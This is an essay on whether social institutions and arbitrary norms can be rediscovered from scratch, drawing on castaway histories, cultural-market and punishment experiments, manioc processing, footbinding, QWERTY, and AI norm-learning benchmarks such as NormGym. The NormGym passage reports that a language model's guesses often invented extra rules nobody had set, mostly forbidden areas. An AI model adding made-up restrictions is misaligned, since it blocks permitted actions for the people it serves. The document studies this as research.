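Christakis acknowledges that castaways were unusual people. Most were men, and many were sailors, marines, traders, convicts or enslaved people. They were used to the strict ranks of life on a ship. His requirement of two months on land is also a problem, because it excludes any group that fell apart in the first week.

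The castaways remembered the institutions they came from, which matters even more for the question of learning from scratch. The men of the Grafton elected a leader, agreed that they could vote him out, and wrote their rules on a blank page of the captain's Bible. The Blenden Hall was wrecked in the South Atlantic in 1821, and after some of its crew made a violent attack, the captain tried to have the ringleaders flogged, a standard punishment at sea. Half of the Julia Ann's castaways were Mormons, and their captain found them "so easy to be governed". Like the gold miners and whalers, these groups were adapting rules they already knew to a new place.

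### Eight charts for the same songs

None of these cases shows what would have happened if the same people had started over under the same conditions. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this with a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which started at zero.

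Different songs became hits in different worlds, even though every world had the same songs and the same kind of listener. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the visitors who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Duncan Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

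In a second experiment, the website listed the songs in order of downloads, so that visitors noticed popularity more. The gap between hits and failures grew, and so did the differences between worlds. Stronger social influence therefore made each world's preferences look clearer, but made it harder to predict which songs would succeed there.

Early luck does not always last. *Leading the Herd Astray* inverted the popularity rankings in a similar market with 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs tended to recover over time.

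The music markets suggest that the features of an institution lie on a sliding scale from core to arbitrary, whereas the thesis treats each one as either core or arbitrary. If one option is far better than the others, nearly every group that starts again will find it. If several are about as good, each group may pick a different one, as groups do in naming games. The listeners' judgments of quality were also partly inherited, since they had grown up with the pop music of their time. Listeners from another century might have agreed on a different best song.

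### How much punishment?

If reciprocity and punishment belong to the functional core, people everywhere should have some version of both. Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) reports results from 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26 percent of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In two groups in New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates obligations.

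*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) describes a game in which a bystander could give up a fifth of their own money to take three times that amount from a player who had divided a sum unfairly. In all 15 populations, people became more willing to punish as the division became more unequal. But when one player kept everything, about a quarter of bystanders among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia punished that player, compared with more than 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

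A game with a stranger's money may not reflect how people handle real offences. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* reviews two field studies whose findings differ in a similar way. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, an analysis of 333 customary court cases found that third parties often played important roles, mainly in restoring relationships. Among the Mentawai of Indonesia, a study of 444 offences found no evidence that third parties punished anyone. Victims demanded the penalty, and outsiders mediated. Large modern societies also differ. *Cultural Individualism–Collectivism and Third‐Party Punishment and Compensation* (Ye and Wang, 2025) found that Chinese participants were more willing than Americans both to punish offenders and to compensate victims in realistic court scenarios.

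The differences between these societies matter for Step 1 of the thesis, which says that groups facing the same problem need certain features in common, even though these societies were not starting again. All of them seem to respond to unfairness in some way. But the strength of the response and who is expected to make it vary so much that an agent that had discovered punishment in a closed simulation would still not know whether a Mentawai bystander should fine a thief or help the two sides make peace.

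### What the learners already had

Every group in these cases began with brains and bodies that evolution had already shaped. An isolated finch has never heard a song, but it has the throat and brain of a species that has been singing for millions of years. *Creating a communication system from scratch*, a study in which hearing people invented gestures, gives as its main limitation that its participants "have modern day brains and already speak a language". Deaf children who invent home signs don't already have a language, but they still have modern brains.

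This makes it hard to say how much of a recovered structure comes from the problem and how much from the learner. Long syllables may disappear from finch song because they communicate badly, or because young finches find them hard to copy. If the second explanation is right, a chain of artificial neural networks starting from the same isolate's song would drift towards whatever those networks copy easily, which need not be normal finch song. The problem itself is more likely to favour separate signs for rolling and descending, since any learner with a limited stock of signals gains by recombining them. But Senghas and colleagues attribute that change to the way children learn, and adults in the same community, with the same need to communicate, did not fully adopt it.

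In most of the human cases, people also had some remembered culture to draw on. The Nicaraguan children had their families' gestures, the music listeners had their tastes, and the castaways could have recited much of the law they had grown up under. A programmer who wanted machines to repeat any of these recoveries might have to supply some of what those people already had, and nobody has yet listed what that includes.

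## Do inherited rules hold knowledge that would be hard to find again?

A group that starts again may drop a rule because it seems pointless, then find out years later what the rule was for. Such rules complicate the thesis's division between a functional core and arbitrary content. A rule with a hidden function belongs to the core, but the people who follow it may think of it as mere custom, and a learner who starts without the rule might take thousands of years to find it.

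### Rules that nobody designed

In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that civilisation depends on rules of this kind, mainly those about property, honesty, contract and trade. In his account, groups take up practices for many reasons, including accident. Some practices help a group produce more and support more people, even if nobody in the group knows why. These groups grow and displace others, and their practices spread with them. After many generations, people follow rules that suit their circumstances better than any they could have worked out themselves.

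He claimed that a rule's survival puts the burden of proof on those who want to change it, but he did not conclude that every old rule is good. Rulers have often interfered with the process by force, and he pointed out that cockroaches have also survived for a long time, though they have no moral value.

Steele, in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection* (1987), doubts that the process works even that well. If successful groups spread by conquest, they should impose their culture on the people they conquer, but the grandchildren of the Scandinavians who conquered Normandy spoke only Norman French. If they spread by having more children, cities should have outgrown the countryside, and for much of history they didn't. If other groups imitate them, the imitators have to judge which practices made them successful, which is the kind of reasoning Hayek wanted to do without. Selection also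 needs many separate groups, and England was only one. Steele finds it more plausible that individuals try things and keep what works.

In Hayek's account, selection acts on a group's whole culture, so a useless or harmful rule could spread because the group that had it succeeded for other reasons.

### Bitter roots and reef fish

Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist who led the ultimatum game study in small-scale societies, gives more concrete examples in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The best known concerns manioc, or cassava, a starchy root first domesticated in the Americas. Bitter varieties grow well in poor soil, partly because they produce cyanide, which keeps insects away. In a passage included in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Henrich explains that badly prepared manioc can taste fine but slowly poison people, who may develop goitres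 or lose the use of their legs after years of eating it.

Peoples in the Amazon scrape, grate, soak and boil cassava roots, then let them stand for two days, according to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Boiling removes the bitterness and most of the cyanide, so a cook can taste that the early steps help. The two-day wait removes a residue that the cook can't taste. Since everyone waits, the cook has probably never seen anybody fall ill from eating the roots too soon. A cook who skipped the wait would save two days and might notice no harm for years. Henrich, quoted in Nautilus, describes the steps as "causally opaque" to anyone learning them.

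Portuguese traders brought manioc from South America to Africa centuries ago, and cyanide poisoning from it is still a public health problem there. Researchers have not found the same disorders among the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon. This contrast suggests that the full procedure for removing the cyanide is hard to rediscover. But *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, an online comment on Henrich's book, raises the possibility that Amazonians have evolved to clear cyanide more effectively. Outbreaks in Africa also tend to occur during droughts and wars, when hungry people may know the procedure but cut it short.

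Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, accept that a technique like this is valuable and hard for one person to invent, but question whether people follow it on blind faith. Their question is about how traditions survive, so it matters less for a learner without the tradition, who has to discover the two-day wait either way.

Henrich's other main example comes from Fiji, where taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat certain reef fish. CIFAR reports that none of the women knew why, but Henrich and Natalie Henrich found that the taboos covered the species most likely to carry ciguatera, a toxin that can harm fetuses and infants. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites their estimate that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning during pregnancy by 30 percent. The overlap between the taboos and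 the toxic species is better evidence of a hidden function than the taboos' age would be, because a fish's toxicity doesn't depend on the custom.

Many other taboos look much less wise:

- The same Ethiopian study says that pregnancy taboos on foods such as milk, eggs and fruit contribute to undernutrition.
- In South Africa's Eastern Cape, some women avoid fish, potatoes and peaches during pregnancy. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* found no established link between the forbidden foods and the harms that the women feared.
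- In parts of Papua New Guinea, menstruating women may not eat fresh meat. *Food taboos*, a review, observes that some taboos in the country reserve certain foods for one section of society.

People who follow taboos can sometimes explain them. *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit*, a study in rural Cambodia, found that women avoided most of the foods they gave up around childbirth for the stated sake of their own health or the baby's. Tradition accounted for only 4 percent of their reasons. People can be wrong about such reasons. The Fijian case shows that customs can contain useful medical knowledge, but not how often they do, and nobody seems to have measured what share of the world's food taboos protect anyone.

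### A faster wheel

In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether a device can improve over generations without its makers understanding it better. They gave French students a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and everyone after the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

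On the final attempt, the wheels of the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour, taking about 29 seconds to roll down the track. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds, and the fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their attempts, the students were tested on their understanding by predicting which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5, so their understanding had not improved with the wheels.

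In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without theories. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and they narrowed what the next student tried. Students who inherited a theory about how far the weights should be from the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they learned less about the advantage of an unbalanced one.

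The experiment supports Hayek's claim that know-how can accumulate without understanding. It does not test his claim that successful groups displace others, since the students simply kept what worked, as Steele would expect. It was also an easy case, because the students' intuitions helped them avoid many bad arrangements and they got an accurate result within half a minute, while a manioc cook might wait ten years for one. Keeping what works without knowing why is roughly what reinforcement learning does, so the result should encourage people who want machines to find such rules themselves.

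### Bad rules last too

A custom's survival for centuries does not prove that it is useful. Footbinding lasted for about a thousand years in China. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, describes how families bent the toes of girls aged about six to eight under the foot and bandaged them tightly, to produce a foot four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten died.

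Mackie explains footbinding as a convention of the marriage market. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet, so a family that gave up binding on its own would have ruined its daughter's chances of marriage. Nobody had to punish such a family, which helps explain how such a harmful rule could last. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 but failed, despite severe penalties. From 1874, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A member's daughter could then expect to find a husband among the other members' sons. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area, 99 percent of girls had bound feet in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and none in 1919.

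Even if a rule has a function, it may not benefit the people who follow it. Mackie traces footbinding to the imperial palace, where it may have served an emperor with thousands of consorts who wanted to be sure that their children were his. Families then competed to place their daughters with richer men, and the custom spread down through society.

Economists have argued for decades over a much milder example. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, claimed that the QWERTY keyboard became standard by historical accident. In the early 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, but then typing schools began to teach touch typing on them. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, which gave new typists more reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s the industry had settled on what David called "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy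 experiments from the 1940s, in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative. One of their objections was that the Navy had measured its two groups of typists differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' speeds on their first and last days, but averaged the QWERTY typists' speeds over the first four days and the last four, which makes the QWERTY typists' improvement look smaller. Their conclusion weakens the keyboard as an example of a bad convention, but doesn't affect the example of footbinding. The keyboard dispute is also about whether markets choose bad standards, and customs such as food taboos don't compete for buyers.

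The layout also had a function that later typists couldn't see. On early typewriters, neighbouring metal arms tended to jam if the typist struck their keys in quick succession. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), worked out which letters had neighbouring arms in an 1896 Remington and searched *A Tale of Two Cities* for those pairs. A risky pair came up about once in 860 words with QWERTY, compared with once in 14 words with the keys in alphabetical order and once in 27 with Dvorak's layout. Laptops still use QWERTY, although they have no arms to jam.

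### A thousand and twenty-four rules

The number of possibilities alone can make a hidden function hard to find. Suppose a useful rule has ten clauses with two options each, such as whether to soak the root before or after grating it, and only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations works. If a community needs a 25-year generation to see the effects of each combination, as it might with a slow poison, trying them all takes 25,600 years, about twice as long as people have farmed. A simulator that runs a generation in one second would try them all in about 17 minutes.

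Only one way of preparing the root keeps people healthy, so a learner that tries it can tell that it is the right one. In contrast, a learner can't compute which side of the road a society drives on, because both sides work equally well.

Real communities may not have to search so blindly. If each clause helps a little by itself and people can see the benefit, they can change one clause per generation and keep the change if it works. They would then settle all ten clauses in 11 generations, or 275 years. Extra computation matters most when the clauses only work together, but each new clause doubles the search. The simulator would need 34 years for thirty clauses and almost 35,000 years for forty.

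Rare events make the search longer still. Suppose the rule is about storing grain and helps only in a severe drought, which has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. A 25-year test has only about a 22 percent chance of including such a drought, so the rule would usually look like a waste of grain. Running each of the 1,024 combinations for 300 years raises that chance to 95 percent. The simulator can do this in about three and a half hours, but the runs can show the rule's benefit only if the simulator includes severe droughts.

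### Getting the consequences right

Suppose a programmer knows that bitter manioc can kill people quickly but has never heard of chronic poisoning. The programmer builds a simulation in which cooks learn to prepare the roots by trial and error. The cooks learn to scrape, soak and boil them. They also learn to eat them immediately, because waiting two days leaves them hungry and brings no benefit in the simulation. Running the simulation longer would only make the programmer more confident in the wrong answer.

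To produce the right rule, the simulator has to include how much cyanide is left after boiling, how quickly it disappears, and what small doses do to a body over decades. A programmer who knew enough to include all this would already know what the wait is for.

Building the simulator from general chemistry and physiology would avoid this circle. It would then include cyanide even if nobody had thought about manioc, and the agents could make a real discovery. But modelling a human body in such detail takes far more computing than moving agents around a grid of berries. If a generation took a day to simulate instead of a second, the 1,024 combinations would take nearly three years. Social consequences may be harder to model than chemical ones, because the effects of a property rule depend on how people respond to it. In Hayek's view, these responses draw on local knowledge scattered among millions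 of people.

Sometimes the simulator also has to model the right period of history. Kay's search of Dickens was in effect a small simulation, and it worked because it included the old machine's layout. Agents typing on simulated laptops would have no reason to keep risky pairs of letters apart and would probably never arrive at QWERTY.

### Creatures with other needs

Many human institutions serve the needs of creatures that eat, grow old, raise children and forget things, and agents without those needs would have no reason to develop these institutions. For example, an agent that doesn't eat wouldn't need rules for removing cyanide from food.

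Mackie's explanation of footbinding depends on the assumption that people strongly want to raise their own biological children. In most earlier societies, marriage helped provide the support a woman needed while raising them and the assurance a man wanted that they were his. Agents that a programmer copies from a file have no childhood, and their origin is never in doubt. If they also never die, they don't need rules about who inherits property. Witnesses and written contracts are useful when people forget what they promised, or say they have, so agents with a perfect shared record could do without them.

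A programmer can add some of these needs. The agents in the berry experiments already eat, and it would be easy to make them grow old and die. When an owner died, the others would have to fight over the vacant field or settle on some rule of succession. For that rule to favour the owner's children, owners would have to care what happens to their children. The programmer would need to decide how much they care, and whether they care as much about a stepchild or a nephew, and these decisions would help determine what kind of family the agents end up with. The programmer could instead let agents reproduce with variation and wait for parental care to evolve, but the agents might end up leaving their offspring to fend for themselves, as sea turtles do after burying their eggs.

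The conditions for rediscovering mourning are harder to program, because people disagree about what mourning does. It may help a family reassign the dead person's duties, or show relatives that they can still count on one another. It may also be a by-product of attachments that were useful while the person was alive. A programmer who left out attachment would probably never see anything like mourning, but one who built in grief would have supplied much of what the agents were supposed to discover.

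Even the right needs may not lead to the same practice. Mackie argues that men's desire to be sure their children were their own, in empires where a few men had very many women, produced footbinding in China and infibulation, the cutting and sewing shut of girls' genitals, in north-east Africa. A simulation with the same desire and inequality might well produce some brutal way of controlling women, but the programmer would have no reason to expect footbinding in particular.

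## Can an agent learn arbitrary rules by living among people?

An agent can learn a custom from people who follow it without sharing the desires behind it. It can learn the rule from written records, as today's language models mostly do, or by living among those people. Living among people matters to anyone who wants machines to learn from experience, because Silver and Sutton count contact with people as part of experience.

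Children learn rules from the people around them long before they can read. Three-year-olds who have only once seen an adult use an object correctly will protest when somebody uses it differently, according to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a paper on children in the Congo Basin. They protest even when they aren't taking part in the activity, as *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions* points out, and they talk about how "we" do it rather than what they would prefer. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* notes that young children also copy new actions from people who have no intention of teaching.

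Young children don't copy everything. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half chose the items they liked for a pretend tea party and then heard somebody recommend others. They gave up their own choice only 28 percent of the time when the speaker described what people always do, and less often when the speaker stated a personal preference. Young children seem to expect a shared way of doing things, and this expectation lets them learn a rule from a single example.

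### Fifty invented rules

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether machines can learn arbitrary rules this way. An agent enters a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine other customers. Its task has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a particular door. Anyone who breaks a hidden rule is marked with a red X for one step. The rule never blocks anyone's way, so the agent can break it and still finish the task. Each goal earns 10 points and each violation loses 20, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

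The researchers wrote 50 rules, and made them arbitrary so that no model could have learned them from its training data. Some rules forbid one of the doors or a group of seats. Others allow people to walk only on even-numbered turns, or assign each door to customers with a certain shirt colour. Sixteen rules govern the shape of the queue, which might have to bend one step to the left or zigzag away from the counter.

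The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. If it is a language model, it writes down its current guess as it goes. The researchers then freeze the last guess and run six tests, three in the same café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. In every test the shortest route breaks the rule, so the newcomer can't comply by luck just by taking that route.

| Learner | Goals reached, same café | Task finished without a violation, same café | Task finished without a violation, new building |
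|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Trained from scratch, first network design | 10.7% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Trained from scratch, second network design | 16.0% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each of 25 rules | 100.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

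Fifty people each tried two rules, and Li and colleagues reported only the best performance on each rule. The human row therefore shows that people can solve the tests, but not how well a typical person would do. Comparing the two GPT-5.6 Sol rows is more useful. The model could obey almost any rule once it was told what the rule was, so its main difficulty was finding the rule.

The agents trained from scratch failed differently. Li and colleagues gave them a million steps on each rule, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. Agents with the first network design reached every goal when the penalties for violations and collisions were removed, but about one goal in ten with the penalties in place. They had probably learned that walking towards a goal tends to end in a penalty, and so mostly stopped trying.

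The language models had an advantage in this comparison because they had already been trained on text about cafés, queues and rules, while the agents trained from scratch also had to learn how to get to a counter. The language models' scores suggest that reading about other people's rules helps a newcomer learn a rule that nobody has written down, but they don't show that experience can replace records.

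### Learning from one's own mistakes

The language models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others penalised, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or combined with their own experience. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody may move within six squares of a customer from another group. Over the next 56 steps, the other customers made 173 such moves without penalty, but the model kept its guess until one of its own moves was penalised.

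The models' limited memory may have contributed to this. Each model's memory held only the last ten steps and up to five older ones that had ended in a penalty, so most examples of compliant behaviour soon dropped out. But a ten-step stretch of that run contained, on average, about 30 moves that contradicted the belief.

The models did more than copy the other customers. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other customers an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight, so it could usually tell a norm from a habit. The models more often erred by inventing extra rules. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 percent of the rules had no basis in the real rule, and many of these were about areas it thought customers had to avoid.

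The researchers also tried to train this skill in a small language model that had never finished a task without breaking a rule. They trained it on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. It did best when taught both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other customers' moves were permitted, succeeding in 13.7 percent of tests. But it still hardly ever changed its decisions after watching others. The training lasted only 200 updates, so this is weak evidence about what a larger effort could achieve.

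Learning the rule in a real café would be harder. In the simulation, every violation brings an immediate, visible penalty, the rule never changes, and the other customers are simple programs. Real customers might say nothing to the newcomer and complain to a friend later.

### What watching can tell a learner

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed a learner that infers rules from other agents' behaviour. It assumes that the others share a set of rules and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests. If an agent passes up something it would normally want, the learner takes this as a sign that a rule forbids it.

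Suppose the possible rule is that nobody may pick apples on a neighbour's land. The learner begins by giving it a 10 percent chance of being in force, or odds of 1 to 9. Then it sees a hungry agent walk past a neighbour's apple. Agents would do this 90 percent of the time if the rule existed and 20 percent of the time if it didn't, perhaps because they were heading somewhere else. Bayes' rule gives

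new odds = old odds × (0.9 / 0.2) = (1/9) × 4.5 = 0.5,

which is a probability of one third. If the learner sees the same thing three more times, the probability rises to 69 percent, 91 percent and then 98 percent. Now it sees somebody take an apple, which would happen 10 percent of the time with the rule and 80 percent without it. This divides the odds by eight, and the probability falls to 85 percent. A single thief therefore doesn't convince the learner that theft is allowed.

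The same arithmetic shows how much evidence GPT-5.6 Sol ignored. Even a learner who thought half of all violations go unpunished should have halved the odds of its supposed rule each time a move that broke the rule went unpunished. After ten such moves, the odds would have fallen more than a thousandfold.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated orchard where three experienced agents followed five rules about apples, payment and cleaning the river. The learner had a list of 68 possible rules. It learned most of the five within 300 steps just by watching the experienced agents, whereas earlier agents that learned from sanctions by trial and error had needed millions of steps. There are about ten million ways to choose five rules from 68, so identifying the right five takes about 23 bits of information, which the learner had to get from the experienced agents' ordinary behaviour.

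The designers also supplied a good deal, including the list of candidate rules, the assumption that rules are shared, a model of the orchard, and a motive to comply. By the end, the learner had accepted 83 percent of the real rules, but only 32 percent of the rules it had accepted were real. For example, it concluded that agents may not move when more than 55 percent of the river is dirty, apparently because the others always cleaned the river before it got that bad. It was also slow to learn that farmers must pay the cleaners, since the farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which can make it look to a newcomer as if there is no such rule.

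### Learning how to inherit

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan programmed their learner to infer rules from what others do. Agents can also learn a simpler form of this ability by trial and error, without human data. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Google DeepMind, 2022) introduced such agents, and *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) described the experiments in full.

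Each agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in an order that changed at random in every episode. It gained a point for each correct sphere and lost a point for each wrong one. With five spheres, an agent that guessed an order had one chance in twelve of being right. A scripted guide that knew the order was present for part of the training. The agents first learned to follow the guide, and later to remember its route and repeat it after the guide had left. They also copied a person who took the guide's place, although they had never trained on human behaviour.

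In one test, each order earned the same reward forwards or backwards, so the direction was arbitrary, like the side of the road people drive on. Over 1,000 trials, the agent always went round in the direction the guide had shown it.

The agents developed this ability only with memory, a guide that came and went, and additional training to predict where the guide was. In complicated landscapes, they also needed the difficulty to increase gradually. Agents that trained without a guide learned to avoid the spheres altogether, much as the agents trained from scratch in the café seem to have stopped pursuing their goals.

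Like the training with varied partners in Overcooked, these experiments suggest that a closed simulation can prepare an agent to learn conventions that exist only outside the simulation. A developer could train agents in thousands of invented societies, each with different rules, before introducing them to people. The agents would start out knowing no human conventions but might learn them quickly.

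The evidence for this is still narrow. The only human demonstrator was a member of the research team, and following a route is much simpler than understanding a rule. Bhoopchand and colleagues didn't establish whether the agents remembered the order of the spheres or only the path between them. The agents also copied wrong routes and kept repeating them after the guide had left, even though this lost them points. The researchers attribute this to training with guides that were almost never wrong, and suggest adding unreliable guides to the training.

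### What language models have read

A machine can learn a lot about manners from records. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's own ratings were that close overall. Three later models did better than at least 96 percent of the participants.

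The people were at an unfair disadvantage because they gave their own opinions, while the model estimated an average. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this disadvantage by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. The six models it tested still clearly outperformed the average person. But different models tended to make the same mistakes, so combining their estimates hardly helped. Combining models with people worked better than either alone. In the earlier study, for example, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while Americans rated it at 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the Americans were thinking of hymns and scripture.

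All of this concerns one heavily documented country. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who rated 150 scenarios. Within a typical society, the models were good at telling acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the survey, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They were much worse at telling which societies accept a given behaviour more than others do. The average correlation for this was 0.23 to 0.33, and the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size.

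The models' answers captured what most societies have in common far better than what sets each one apart, which counts against the idea that text can supply the arbitrary content of a society's rules. Part of the gap may arise because the questions didn't draw out everything the models had learned, since asking in the local language helped a little. The survey also relied mainly on students, although asking one model specifically about students made almost no difference.

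A model that knows a rule may still fail to apply it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave three models everyday goals in simulated scenes, such as getting across a road with a marked crossing. The models reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7 percent. They complied more often after a hint about the type of norm, and more often still when told the rule. For one model, a description of the relevant objects in the scene helped more than a list of general norms from a large database. The models seem to have known the rules but not noticed when the rules applied.

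### What nobody writes down

People write about what they argue over, laugh at or find exciting, and rarely about what everyone around them already knows, so written records give a distorted sample of a society's rules. This may explain why the models in the 90-society study were best at ranking societies on kissing and flirting, and poor at ranking them on talking and reading a newspaper. Strimling and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why all four of their models overestimated Americans' tolerance of kissing at the cinema: couples kiss at the cinema in stories more often than anyone describes how it annoys the people sitting nearby.

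Many rules are also too local for anyone to write down. For example, customers at one bakery might always let an old man from across the road go straight to the front of the queue. To learn this rule, a model trained on all the writing in the world would still have to see it followed or hear about it from a customer.

Other rules change faster than the written records of them. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, the paper on the 90-society survey, reports that many norms have loosened in recent decades. Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models how ratings in 26 of the societies had changed over twenty years. Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right 56 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65 percent of the time, but the other three models did worse than that guess, scoring between 46 and 52 percent.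 Old text remains in the training data after a rule has changed, and it may be undated.

The evidence that models do worst on societies with few written records is weaker than one might expect. The models made larger errors for less developed societies, but most of this pattern disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. They found a clearer bias when they didn't name a society. Three of the four models then gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia.

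Some unwritten rules have been recorded by anthropologists who lived with people and wrote down what they saw. For example, we know how the Mentawai handle theft because researchers collected cases there. A model can learn such a rule from text only because someone first learned it in person.

### Choosing between records and company

Learning a rule from text takes far less time and human effort than learning it in person. A company can train a model on a million etiquette columns once and copy the result to every machine it sells. An agent that learns in person takes up other people's time, and its interactions with them can't be sped up. If each step in the simulated café took a second, learning one rule would take a little over three minutes at 200 steps, but almost twelve days at a million. Learning in person is therefore practical only for agents that already learn quickly. Once one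 robot has learned the local rule, though, it can pass it on to the others.

An agent learns local and recent rules better by living among people than by reading, as long as those rules come up often. If a village holds a ceremony about once every ten years, a robot that stays for one year has roughly a 10 percent chance of seeing it. In the orchard experiments, where new agents replaced older ones that died, a ban on picking too many apples survived even with lifespans of only 50 steps. But the group forgot the duties that belonged to particular roles, even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because newcomers saw so few examples. Text can preserve a rule that nobody has used for a century, and it is the only way to learn the manners of people who are all dead.

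A newcomer does the most harm if it learns mainly by breaking rules, as the language models in the café did. The harm is small when the penalty is a frown, but a robot that learned to prepare bitter manioc this way could poison someone. Learning by watching people is much safer, so the models' failure to do it is a practical problem as well as a scientific one.

An agent can also combine learning from text with learning from observation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the initial probabilities for a learner like theirs. In the apple example, the learner started at 10 percent and needed four observations to become at least 95 percent sure of the rule. It would have needed only two if text had led it to start at 50 percent, and six if text had misled it into starting at 1 percent. A bad initial guess from text therefore delays the learner only slightly, provided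 that it keeps observing and updates its beliefs properly.

A learner can't find out by either route whether a rule is worth following. An agent that lived in Tinghsien when almost every girl there had bound feet would have learned the custom quickly and with great confidence. But it couldn't have learned from what it saw in the district that families elsewhere found husbands for their daughters without binding their feet.

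## How far does the bitter lesson reach into social knowledge?

A programmer could write the rules of queuing into a bakery robot's software so that the robot doesn't have to learn them. The usual argument against this is Sutton's bitter lesson, which holds that general methods using more computation eventually beat built-in human knowledge. But an agent that has never had any contact with a society can't work out which arbitrary rules that society follows, no matter how much computation it uses. Whether this makes social rules an exception to the lesson depends on what Sutton was warning against.

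### What the 2019 essay covers

Sutton drew the lesson from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he argued, researchers built their own understanding into programs, which helped in the short run and satisfied them. Progress then levelled off, and programs that relied on search and learning overtook theirs. In 1997 a chess program used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Researchers who had tried to exploit the structure of chess objected that people didn't play that way.

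Near the end of "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that the contents of minds are so complex that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, "multiple agents" or symmetries. He wrote that all of these belong to the "arbitrary, intrinsically-complex, outside world", and that researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

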